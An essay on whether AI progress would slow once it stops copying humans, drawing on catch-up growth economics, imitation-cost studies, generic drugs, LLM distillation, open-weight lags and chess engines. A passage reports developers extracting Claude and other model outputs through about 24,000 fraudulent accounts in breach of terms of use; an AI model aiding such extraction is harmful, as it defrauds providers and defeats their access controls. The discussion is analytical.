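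Part of the explanation is absorptive capacity, a country's ability to understand and use what others have invented. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, extended Nelson and Phelps's model to include it. In their model, a country's growth from its own inventions, *g*, and its speed of copying, *c*, both rise with education. Total growth is g + c × (T/A − 1) in the version closest to the original and g + c × (1 − A/T) in the logistic version.

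The two versions predict similar growth near the frontier but very different growth far from it. Suppose a country is at 5% of the frontier level and *c* is 2%. Copying adds 38 percentage points a year to its growth in the first version, which no country has ever achieved, and 1.9 points in the second, logistic version. In the logistic version, copying can add at most *c*, however far behind the country is, so the country falls further behind every year if *g* and *c* together are less than the leader's growth rate.

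Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favoured the logistic version. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per adult in 1960 for its productivity to grow faster than America's. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of growth, so this checks the model's fit, not its ability to forecast. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen slightly.

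Economists distinguish two kinds of convergence. Under unconditional convergence, poor countries grow faster than rich ones on average, whatever their circumstances. Under conditional convergence, a country grows faster the further it is below the level that its own schooling, investment and institutions can support. In the early 1990s, Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found conditional convergence of about 2% of the remaining gap a year, which halves the gap in about 35 years. China has converged much faster than that, and Barro later described its growth as surprisingly high.

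Evidence for unconditional convergence is more recent. Dani Rodrik reported in 2013 that labour productivity in formal manufacturing converges by 2 to 3% a year, even without allowing for differences in policy or institutions. Poor countries employ few people in formal manufacturing, so their economies as a whole did not converge. Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You found in 2021 that countries' incomes diverged by about 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995, but converged by about 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. At the later rate, an income gap would take a century to halve. The East Asian cases therefore show how fast copying can go when nearly all conditions favour it.

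Success at copying may later make it harder for a country to reach the frontier. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Fabrizio Zilibotti argued in 2006 that a country far from the frontier does well with large established firms, long relationships between managers and investors, and heavy investment. Near the frontier, picking the best managers and letting new firms replace old ones matter more. Firms that did well under the earlier arrangements have the money and political influence to defend them, so a country can stop catching up before it reaches the frontier.

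The World Bank's *World Development Report 2024* similarly recommends that countries invest first, then bring in foreign technology, and only later add innovation. The few countries that moved quickly to high income did so partly by using crises to change institutions that no longer suited them. The evidence is mostly a handful of successes, with South Korea the Bank's favourite example, so it is hard to say how often old institutions hold a country back.

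### How well does the comparison fit AI?

In one respect, the comparison with countries understates how much an AI that only copies would slow down. A country that only copies can still grow by 2% a year, because other countries keep moving the frontier. An AI system that learns from people approaches a nearly fixed level of skill, since the best mathematicians or lawyers improve little from one year to the next, even though human knowledge grows. In Nelson and Phelps's model, a fixed frontier means that λ is zero, and growth then falls to zero, so an AI that only copies reaches a plateau.

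Developers can improve AI without human examples, so the first of Benhabib and Spiegel's equations is the better comparison. Suppose the best human skill is fixed at 100, an AI starts at 20, and *g* and *c* are both 2% a year. These numbers are only for illustration, since AI ability has no natural unit and has improved much faster than this. The AI improves by 10% a year at first, by 4% a year when it reaches 50, and by 2.5% a year when it reaches 80. It reaches 100 after 40 years and then keeps improving by 2% a year, provided that developers stop training it to copy people once it is ahead of them.

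This path has no kink at human level. Most of the slowing happens long before, so if AI resembled a country in this respect, progress should have started to slow while the systems were still clearly worse than experts. Whether the slowing is visible also depends on the scale. In this example the AI gains 2 points every year until it reaches 100, and more than 2 points a year after that. An ordinary graph of the points would show a straight line that later bends upwards, even though the percentage growth rate had fallen by four fifths.

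To get a sharp kink, we have to assume instead that copying continues at full speed until nothing is left to copy. Countries seem to copy the easiest technologies first, so their growth slows gradually as only the harder ones remain. Language models probably also learn simple and common things first, but they train on elementary textbooks and research papers in the same run, and it isn't obvious that the last part of human skill is harder for them to copy.

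AI also absorbs knowledge differently from countries. A country has to educate each new generation and persuade thousands of firms to change how they work, whereas once a developer has trained one model, every copy has the same skills. So the slow convergence of nations is a poor guide to how long AI takes to catch up with humans. The institutions that hold countries back also have only a loose counterpart in AI, perhaps a developer whose methods and staff are all organised around collecting human examples.

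The largest difference concerns the 2% growth rate itself. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy points out that American growth stayed near 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, modern chemistry and computers. He thinks the tasks people still have to do hold back the rest, so even large advances in automation leave growth about where it was. Besiroglu replies that growth at the frontier has been slow because the number of people who can have new ideas grows slowly, and that AI would remove this limit. If AI comes to automate most tasks, Besiroglu sees a 65% chance that growth will be at least ten times the past rate for a decade or more. Clancy puts the chance at 10 to 20%.

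If Besiroglu is right, growth from invention could become faster than growth from copying has ever been. Latham-Proença uses a scenario in which growth at the frontier rises over 15 years from 2% a year to 18%, which is more than twice the fastest rate in East Asia. The 18% is a benchmark from an economic model of full automation, not a forecast. In the same scenario, copying countries that get the benefits of AI ten years late fall behind, ending up with about a fifth of the income they would have had without the delay.

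## What does it cost a firm to copy an invention?

National growth rates mix the gains from copying with the gains from building roads and factories. Studies of single products are more relevant to the slowdown argument because they compare what one firm spent on an invention with what another spent on copying it. On average, the copy costs about two thirds as much. That figure leaves out the innovator's failed projects, and copying looks much cheaper once they are included.

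### The first measurements

Economists had long argued that cheap imitation discourages invention, but nobody had measured what imitation costs until Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published *Imitation Costs and Patents* in 1981. They collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States.

Mansfield explains in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that the imitation cost covered everything a rival spent to develop a legal copy and bring it to market. This included applied research, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, the start of production and marketing, and, if the innovator held a patent, inventing around it. Imitation time ran from the start of the rival's applied research to the day the copy went on sale. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the researchers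 relied on detailed estimates from the innovating firm.

Copying cost 65% as much as the original on average and took 70% as long. The averages hide a wide spread, which Nishimura (2018) reproduces in *コピーの実態*, a Japanese review of research on copying:

| Cost of copying, as a share of the innovator's cost | Number of products |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | 4 |
| 20–40% | 5 |
| 40–60% | 9 |
| 60–80% | 13 |
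| 80–100% | 10 |
| 100% or more | 7 |

Only 4 of the 48 products cost less than a fifth as much to copy as to invent, and 7 cost at least as much to copy as to invent. These seven copies were no better than the originals. Mansfield says that in many of these cases the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products, which its patents did not reveal and its rivals could not easily get.

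Copying saved the most when research made up a large share of the innovator's costs. According to Nishimura's summary, each extra percentage point of applied research in those costs lowered the cost ratio by about 0.7 points. This makes sense because a copier can skip much of the research but still needs a factory and a sales campaign. The average of 65% therefore partly reflects costs that have little to do with knowledge.

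Patents gave only limited protection against copying. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of 11%. The increase was about 30% for drugs, 10% for chemicals, and 7% for electronics and machinery. A patent would have made two of the unpatented products cheaper to copy, because the innovator would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret.

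### The Yale survey

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) is a larger study, based on opinions instead of accounts. It surveyed 650 research executives in 130 industries. They estimated what it would typically cost to duplicate a competitor's innovation, as a percentage of the competitor's research and development (R&D) cost, and how long it would take to have a significant effect on the market. The table gives their answers for new products, which were very similar to those for new manufacturing processes.

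| Type of new product | Cost of copying in the median industry | Time in the median industry | Industries where copying costs more than the original R&D, or can't be done in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unpatented | 26–50% | 6–12 months | 5 of 127 |
| Ordinary, patented | 51–75% | 1–3 years | 11 of 127 |
| Major, unpatented | 51–75% | 1–3 years | 11 of 127 |
| Major, patented | 76–100% | 1–3 years | 42 of 127 |

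These estimates are rough, and executives from the same industry often disagreed about costs, but the results fit those from 1981 fairly well. They also indicate that copying saves proportionally less on major inventions than on ordinary ones. The rows for unpatented products are the better guide to how hard copying is in itself, because patents add a legal obstacle. Even without a patent, a major invention typically cost more than half as much to copy as to develop.

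### Why copying is cheaper, and why it still costs so much

A copier knows from the start that the invention works, which the innovator had to find out. If it can tell from the product which approach succeeded, it can also ignore the approaches that failed. Often it can buy the product and take it apart. The executives in the Yale survey rated such reverse engineering at 4.8 out of 7 for learning about rivals' new products, but at only 4.1 for new processes, which are harder to inspect from outside.

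Levin and colleagues cite a 1985 survey in which Mansfield found that rivals usually knew within 6 to 12 months what a new product was and how it worked. Copying a major innovation typically took one to three years, so most of the work probably comes after a rival understands the product.

Some of that work is acquiring tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from experience and find hard to write down. Complex products also take more work to copy. Guided missiles, welding equipment and some other machinery were very expensive to copy with or without patents, presumably because taking apart a complex product doesn't show how to make it. A firm copying a product may also need its own production equipment and regulatory approval. In the 1981 study, having to run clinical trials for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised the cost ratio by about 31 percentage points.

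The evidence on tacit knowledge is mixed. In a 1995 study of 35 important Swedish innovations, Udo Zander and Bruce Kogut found that firms moved a technology between their own sites faster when they could write it down and teach it. But Nishimura reports that neither factor had a statistically significant effect on how soon competitors copied the technology. With so few innovations, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

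A firm also needs to do its own research before it can copy well. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argue that firms pay for R&D partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. If so, knowledge that leaks between firms may encourage research, although economists had usually expected it to discourage research. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they suggest that a firm's absorptive capacity, its ability to recognize and use outside knowledge, depends largely on what it already knows about related subjects.

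Two results of the Yale survey fit this account. The executives rated independent R&D as the best way to learn about a rival's technology, ahead of licensing and reverse engineering. They also thought that in a typical industry only three to five firms could copy a major innovation, and six to ten could copy an ordinary one. A firm outside that group would probably need years of preparation first, which the cost ratios don't include.

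### Generic drugs

Copying is cheapest, relative to inventing, for simple generic drugs. A generic has the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug and must act the same way in the body. *Cost of Generic Drug Development and Approval* (Sertkaya, Lord and Berger, 2021), a report for the US health department, estimates in one example that it costs about $2.4 million to copy an ordinary pill whose patent has expired and for which the FDA accepts laboratory tests in place of a study in people. This includes $1 million for matching the active ingredient, $350,000 for developing the formulation, $525,000 for manufacturing test batches and about $420,000 for the application, which is mostly FDA fees.

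A new drug costs about 70 times as much to develop as a generic. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates an average of $172.7 million for a drug that reaches the market, before counting any failures. A generic takes about five years, while a new drug takes just under ten from the start of laboratory and animal testing to approval. Copying saves proportionally far less time than money, because formulation work and regulatory review take time even when they cost little.

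This saving depends on the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which let the maker of a generic rely on the original drug's animal studies and human trials and show only that its version was equivalent. Before then, it usually had to repeat those studies and trials. In Mansfield's sample, which predates the act, 11 of the 16 drugs cost at least 60% as much to copy as to develop, and only one cost less than 20%. The comparison is loose because some of those copies may have been different molecules designed to get around a patent, but it suggests that reusing the trial results accounts for much of the saving.

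Copying is also expensive when it is hard to prove that the copy is equivalent to the original. According to the 2021 report, testing a generic inhaler for a clinical effect in patients takes 900 people at $50,000 each, or $45 million, with only a 50% chance of success. The simplest drugs that need a study in people require only 50 healthy volunteers at $2,000 each, or $100,000.

### The cost of a success and the cost of the search

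An innovator pays for the attempt that works and for the failed attempts before it. A copier can save on both, but studies of copying often measure only the savings on the successful attempt.

Suppose each attempt at an invention costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. A firm then needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get one success, so it should expect to spend *c*/*p*. Of this, *c* pays for the successful attempt and *c*(1 − *p*)/*p* pays for the search, meaning the failed attempts. If one attempt in four succeeds, the search costs three times as much as the successful attempt.

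Drug candidates fail at different stages, so the calculation divides the cost of each stage by the chance that a candidate entering it will reach the market. Laboratory and animal testing costs about $11.8 million per candidate. Only 8.5% of the candidates that start this testing are approved, which brings its cost to about $139 million per approved drug. The largest trials are much more expensive, but most candidates fail before reaching them. Failures therefore only triple the total cost of a new drug, even though nearly twelve candidates start for every one approved.

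The simple generic has a 53% chance of success from the start. Dividing its stage costs by their chances of success, as before, gives about $3.8 million. The last row of the table also includes the cost of capital, which is the return the money could have earned elsewhere during development.

| What the figure includes | New drug | Simple generic | New drug's cost as a multiple of the generic's |
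|---|---|---|---|
| One successful attempt | $172.7 million | $2.4 million | about 70 |
| Failed attempts as well | $515.8 million | $3.8 million | about 135 |
| Failed attempts and cost of capital | $879.3 million | $5.3 million | about 165 |

The search therefore nearly doubles the cost advantage of copying, from a factor of 70 to 135. The exact multiples are uncertain because the 2021 report gives the generic's full cost as $6.5 million in its text but $5.3 million in its detailed calculation, and because the cost of new drugs varies greatly.

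Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, studied 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. The median direct cost was $150 million, but a few extremely expensive drugs raised the mean to $369 million. Adding the cost of capital brought the median to $193 million, and allowing for discontinued products raised it to $708 million. By their figures, failures account for nearly three quarters of the full median cost.

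Mansfield's 65% compares the cost of copying a product with the cost of inventing it, but only for products that reached the market, so it leaves out the money spent on failed projects. Nobody recorded how many failed projects preceded those 48 products. If one project in three had succeeded, all projects had cost the same and copiers had never failed, copying would have cost 0.65/3, or about 22%, of what inventing cost, including failures. Copiers do sometimes fail, which would raise the figure. Failures can also teach the innovator something useful for its next project, so not all of the money is wasted.

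### How much cheaper is "far cheaper"?

These ratios give a rough estimate of how much progress would slow. Suppose a firm with a constant budget has advanced only by copying and then runs out of things to copy. If copying costs 65% as much as inventing, the firm's rate of progress falls to 65% of what it was, a modest slowdown. If copying costs 22% as much, the rate falls by more than three quarters. At the ratio for simple generics, below 2%, progress would look much like a plateau.

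The middle case seems the most relevant to the slowdown argument, because anyone working at the frontier has to pay for dead ends. But the 22% depends on an assumed failure rate, and the direct measurements support a saving of only about a third to a half on most successful products. They don't support a general claim that copying is ten or a hundred times cheaper. Copying can be that much cheaper only when the copier can reuse the most expensive part of the original work, as the makers of simple generics do with clinical trials.

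## How much cheaper is it to copy a leading AI model than to build it first?

A developer that already has a good language model can copy much of a stronger model's reasoning ability for a tiny fraction of what the stronger model cost, but one that starts from nothing saves far less. Followers that matched or nearly matched a leading model three to six months later seem to have used roughly a tenth as much training computation, though the figures for the leaders are partly guesswork.

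### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems, and has the teacher answer them, preferably with its reasoning written out. If the developer can check the answers, it discards the wrong ones. The student then trains on the rest as it would on human writing, by predicting each next token.

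Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original method in 2015, and it also uses the teacher's probabilities. The teacher gives each possible next token *y* a probability *t*(*y*), the student gives it a probability *q*(*y*), and training minimizes −Σ t(y) log₂ q(y). This is the same cross-entropy as in ordinary training, but with the teacher's probabilities in place of human frequencies. One sampled solution might show the teacher factoring an equation. The probabilities would also show that the teacher uses substitution 20% of the time, so the student learns from a single example that both methods are worth trying.

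Outsiders can't do this with most leading models. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to a model don't reveal the information the original method needs. Competitors therefore train on answers sampled from the model and, when they can get them, on reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer.

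A student model can learn far more from even a sampled solution than from a right-or-wrong score. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the student picks the right move half the time at each step. On its own, it solves the problem once in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attempts. Nearly every attempt is scored "wrong", with no indication of which step failed, so a score carries only about 0.01 bits of information on average. A teacher's solution shows the right move at all ten steps. The student had a 50% chance of picking each one, so each carries one bit. The whole solution therefore carries ten bits, about 900 times as much as a score.

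This advantage shrinks as the student improves. Once the student gets each step right 93% of the time, it solves the problem in about half its attempts, and a score and a teacher's solution each carry about one bit. Bits measure how surprising a signal is, not how useful, and much of a real solution is just wording. But the example suggests that copying helps most when the student is far behind and gradually less as it catches up. A score can also reward a solution the teacher would never have found.

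### From copying style to copying reasoning

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reported that training open models on ChatGPT's answers improved their style and their ability to follow instructions, but not their factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the answers had trouble noticing these shortcomings. For a model with 13 billion weights, increasing the copied text from 25 million to 150 million tokens brought essentially no improvement. The paper concluded that a powerful pre-trained model was an advantage that was hard to copy, but that developers with equally good pre-trained models could easily mimic each other's behaviour.

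By 2025 the student models were better, and the teacher models' output included their reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 that January. It used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models on them. These students came from Qwen, a family of models that Alibaba lets anyone download. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the text needed for this training at about 4 billion tokens.

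The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. AIME is a competition for strong American high-school students, MATH is a set of somewhat easier competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The last row shows a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without using R1's solutions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
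|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

The students are smaller relative to R1 than the first column suggests, because R1 has 671 billion weights in total but uses only some of them for each token. The largest student came close to R1 in mathematics but trailed it by more on the science questions, which require more knowledge. The smallest students performed much worse. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it across a broad range of tasks.

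Of the two 32-billion-weight models, the one distilled from R1's solutions scored 72.6% on AIME, while the one trained without them scored 47% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Finding a skill by trial and error also takes many attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned its reasoning by reinforcement learning alone, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempted solutions in each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

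Another project, s1, needed far fewer examples. In early 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 advanced chips. The number of AIME problems the model solved rose from 8 to 17 out of 30, although two of those came from a separate technique that made it keep reasoning when it was about to stop. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the model had probably learned most of what it needed in pre-training, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length.

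How much computation copying saves therefore depends on whether the student's pre-training is counted. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. By that rule, training a model with 32 billion weights on 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the copying itself used about one five-thousandth as much. But Alibaba had already pre-trained the Qwen model on about 18 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as R1. A developer that also had to do the pre-training would have saved little computation.

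### The falling cost of an ability that already exists

Distillation is one reason later models need less computation to match earlier ones. Followers also use better algorithms and better data, and they can read about methods that worked. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the combined effect, measured as the yearly fall in the training computation needed to reach a level of ability that some model has already reached.

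Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this requirement had fallen by about 3 times a year between 2012 and 2023, counting only pre-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) included later stages of training and found a fall of 16 to almost 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of scores on a combined index of benchmarks, the analysis took the models that had reached that score with less computation than any before them and fitted a line to the logarithm of their computation against their release dates. The slope of the line gives the yearly rate. The lower figure is the median across the scores, and the higher one is an average weighted by the analyst's judgement.

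One Qwen model came out seven and a half months after another, used about a tenth of the computation and did better on the benchmarks. At that pace, the computation needed to reach the same performance would fall about fortyfold in a year.

The numbers are very uncertain. Rates for individual scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, because some of the lines rest on only two or three models. One critic argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of computation for their ability. Dropping both reduced the higher estimate only from 57 to 44 times and left the median at 16. Two other objections seem stronger. Developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models do more of their computation when they answer, which is not included in counts of training computation. MIRI's overall guess was 20 times a year,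 with an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2 and 200. The critic's forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13 times, which is fairly close to MIRI's guess.

Epoch AI's best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. The table shows what the different rates imply for a training run that originally cost $100 million, assuming the price of computation stays the same.

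| Yearly fall in computation | Still needed after four months | Still needed after one year | Cost of repeating the run after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 69% | 33% | $33 million |
| 10 times | 46% | 10% | $10 million |
| 16 times | 40% | 6% | $6 million |
| 60 times | 26% | 2% | $2 million |

These rates overstate what a follower gains by copying, because the leader can use many of the same improvements in its next model. Epoch AI attributes much of the fall to better data, including text generated by other models, which is partly distillation. Some of the rest comes from a few methods, such as the Transformer, that save more computation in larger training runs. A developer would benefit from these methods even if it had no leader to copy.

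### How far behind are the followers?

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, while most of the leading American companies keep theirs private. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones roughly measures how long catching up takes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to score as high on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that model's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

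Other measures give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI's index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026, roughly the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

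The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune a model to public test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Companies also have stronger models they haven't released, so followers are further behind the best internal systems than these figures show.

By Raschka's measure, open-weight models have stayed about two to six months behind the leaders since 2024, so they have improved about as fast as the leaders. The catch-up model for countries predicts this for a follower that has already closed most of the gap. We can't infer from this steady gap how fast a developer could improve if it were years behind and had a lot to copy.

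A short lag also limits how much a follower can have learned from the model it matches. Epoch AI notes that even a developer that knew immediately how a new model worked would have to train its own, which might take three months. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. It might have used some of Fable 5.1's answers late in training, but it must have been developing a model of similar strength before Fable 5.1's release.

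### How much of China's progress is copying?

The United States government says Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation. In September 2026, the National Security Agency and two other agencies published a cybersecurity advisory on the practice. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, in violation of the models' terms of use. It calls distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI and says it has shortened their development times and lowered their costs.

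AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had become common in Chinese industry. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

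Some of the advisory's details don't fit its conclusion. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, so those two models could have helped only with later updates. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert had already argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect K3.

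More information is public about an earlier accusation. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's share was about 150,000 exchanges, which Lambert considers too few to matter much. He estimates that the other two collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to make a real difference to the later stages of training. The equivalent dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens.

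Lambert doubts that even this was crucial. Developers use copied answers mainly to get a model started on a new kind of task, then train it much further by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. As this second stage has grown, copied answers have contributed a smaller share of the final performance. Answers from the strongest model also aren't always the best to train on, and adding them to an existing training process sometimes makes the new model worse.

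Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). He points out that reinforcement learning alone raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost as high as the finished R1's. This is good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need a teacher's worked solutions for most of R1's mathematical ability. It doesn't rule out indirect copying, since the *DeepSeek-R1* paper acknowledges that some web pages in the pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

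Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers time and money, especially in areas where they were far behind, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is the main reason for their progress. If it were, their progress should slow sharply once they caught up with the Americans, because they would have no stronger model to copy. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

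### What the headline costs leave out

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a cheap follower. It put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, which covers the computation for the final version at an assumed rental price for the chips, but not earlier research and experiments. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000 by the company's account, again for computation alone.

The US agencies call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but that cost may be fairly modest. Anthropic has charged $15 per million tokens for text from its mid-priced models. At that price, the 150 to 400 billion tokens in Lambert's estimate would cost about $2 million to $6 million. The two companies may have paid less, since the advisory describes developers sharing subscriptions bought in bulk.

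Experiments are a larger omission. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, spend much more computation on experiments than on their final training runs, so having leaders to learn from hasn't spared them most of the experimenting. But figures for the leaders' final training runs exclude experiments too, so a fair comparison has to use either final runs or total budgets for both groups.

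Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 used about an eighth as much computation in its final training run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. The two models had about the same score on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it, using about an eleventh as much computation. The original R1 used about a tenth as much as o1. The estimates for GPT-5 and o1 are speculative, and some of the difference may come from efficient engineering unrelated to copying.

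Total budgets are harder to compare. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, but it was also building stronger models. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer get close to the leading models with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less.

These comparisons usually leave out the computation used to train the teacher, the model being copied, which matters most for the slowdown argument. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% of the computation used to train it. Without BERT to copy, DistilBERT's developers would have had to train both models, using 103% of BERT's training computation. A developer at the frontier is in that position because it has to train the first model that can do something new.

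The leading companies also have examples to copy, but theirs come from people. Millidge points out that American developers pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, while Chinese developers prefer to copy models because this costs far less. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper adds that human solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model needs to learn from. Learning from people is therefore probably less efficient than learning from another model. If so, the leading companies have saved less by copying people than followers save by copying AI, and running out of human examples would slow the leaders less than these cost ratios suggest.

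### Students that passed their teachers

None of the distilled Qwen models in the table above beat R1, but one of them did at competition mathematics after further training. In 2025 the Chinese company Skywork took the 32-billion-weight model and gave it more reinforcement learning, in which it learned from its own attempts at mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. The resulting model, Skywork-OR1, scored 82.2% on the 2024 AIME problems, against R1's 79.8%, and also beat R1 on the 2025 problems. It did no better than R1 at coding.

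Broader examples are less certain. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. He credits fast iteration and high-quality data. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be another example. It scored higher on Raschka's index than Fable 5, and the US agencies say Moonshot used Fable 5's answers to train K3. If the agencies are right, Moonshot surpassed a former teacher model within about five months, although Anthropic had released a better model by then.

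## Did chess programs slow down after beating the world champion?

Chess programs' ratings rose somewhat more slowly after the programs overtook the best human players, but reaching human level does not seem to have caused the slowdown. Early programs copied very little from human games, so even a sharp slowdown at human level could not have been due to a shortage of human examples.

A traditional chess program, or engine, works mainly by searching through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies and so on. It picks the move that leaves it best off if both sides play well. It can't search to the end of the game, so it needs an evaluation function, a formula that scores the positions where the search stops. Until 2020 the strongest engines of this type used formulas written by people, with points for things like extra pieces or a safe king. These formulas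 contained human knowledge, but most of the engines' strength came from looking at far more positions than a person can.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in May 1997. It examined over 200 million positions a second, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025). *Measuring hardware overhang* describes Deep Blue's algorithms as simple by today's standards. The machine's power came from 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips.

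### What a rating means

The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 76%. A lead of 400 gives 91%.

Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, has been one of the strongest chess engines for years. In the forum thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020), Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival engine Komodo, reported a 500-game match between Stockfish 12 and Stockfish 11. The newer version won 180 games, drew 301 and lost 19, scoring 330.5 points, or 66.1%. By the same formula, its lead was 400 × log₁₀(0.661/0.339), or 116 Elo.

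The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. Two groups of players therefore have comparable ratings only if enough of their members play each other. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which runs the longest-lived rating list for engines, used games against people to set its scale in 2000. Those games are weak evidence of how today's engines compare with people, because today's engines play almost entirely against other engines and would beat a person nearly every time. Pohl (2026), who runs one of the lists, calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks realistic human ratings for engines no longer exist.

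Ratings also differ between engine lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. The same volunteer testers produce both lists, but the games start from different sets of shuffled positions.

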